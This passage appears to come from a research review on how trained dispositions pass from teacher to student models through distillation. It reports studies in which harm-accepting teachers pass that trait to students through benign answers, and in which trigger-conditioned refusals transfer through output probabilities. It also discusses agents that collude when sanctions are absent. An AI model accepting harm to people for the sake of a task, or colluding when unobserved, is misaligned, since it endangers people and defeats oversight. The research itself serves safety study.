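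In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (October 2026) found a related effect between different base models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when this serves its task, and another to avoid such harm. Both copies then answered the same science and general reasoning questions. They kept only the correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests or refusals, and trained smaller models on them. They tested these students as agents that had to choose between their task and someone's safety. The table shows how often the students avoided the harmful option.

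| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points | 9.5 points |

Divergence tokens are the places in an answer where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. They make up about 2% of the text and are often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded them from training, the gap shrank considerably but did not close. Excluding an equal number of random tokens made little difference. The gap also remained when a third model paraphrased all the answers.

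Later safety training helped, but it did not remove the teacher's influence. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, raised harm avoidance to 39.3% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher. With the same training, the student of an unmodified teacher reached 52.1%. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and it did not consistently change how students responded to plainly harmful requests.

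The result suggests that removing every violation from governed traces may not be enough. Two purchasing agents could make the same compliant choices under a heavy fine and still leave their students with different attitudes to harm or to rules. But Tang and Yen changed their teachers' dispositions through training, whereas the firms in the market differed only in their prompts. The finding doesn't show that deterrence itself leaves a hidden signal in the text, but it is a reason to examine what a demonstrator is like when no sanction applies.

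The transferred trait may also be broader than the engineer wants. Qin, Luan and colleagues reported in *Governable Individuals* (July 2026) that refusals taught to three small open models transferred as general caution rather than as the operator's specific rule.

### Conditional behaviour passes less easily through text

A disposition such as willingness to accept harm can influence a teacher's word choice on almost any subject, while a behaviour that appears only under a certain condition has fewer chances to affect the rest of its output. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026). They trained two teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. One teacher refused 99% of triggered requests and the other refused 100%. They then trained four students on either text sampled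 from the teachers or the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token, without showing them any triggered refusals.

| Training signal | Average refusal rate on triggered requests |
|---|---|
| None (original students) | 0.8% |
| Sampled number sequences | 1.1% |
| Sampled answers to ordinary requests | 1.1% |
| Output probabilities on number prompts | 5.0% |
| Output probabilities on ordinary requests | 57.5% |

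Among students trained on output probabilities for ordinary requests, individual rates ranged from 19.0% to 85.5%. Knowledge of a benchmark was much easier to pass on. When Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from a difficult science test, the teachers' students improved on average with all four methods, including training on sampled numbers.

The researchers explain the contrast by arguing that a conditional behaviour leaves the teacher's outputs unchanged when the trigger is absent. This fits the results for sampled text, but the behaviour does transfer through output probabilities, so some trace must remain. Sampled text shows only the word the teacher picked, while the full probabilities also include small changes among words it almost never picks. The figures in the table are for the trigger that transferred best out of four, a combination of common words such as "name"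 and "many". Students could encounter those words separately during training, so a rarer trigger would be a harder test.

If a demonstrator in a governed market colludes whenever sanction notices stop, and every recorded run contains notices, the student never sees the collusion. Mansurov and colleagues' results suggest that cloning the sampled text would pass on little of this unseen habit, while matching the demonstrator's output probabilities could pass on much more. The comparison is limited because the refusals in their study depended on an artificial trigger, whereas the firms usually colluded when there were no sanctions. A student built on the same model as the firms would not need to learn the habit from a demonstrator.
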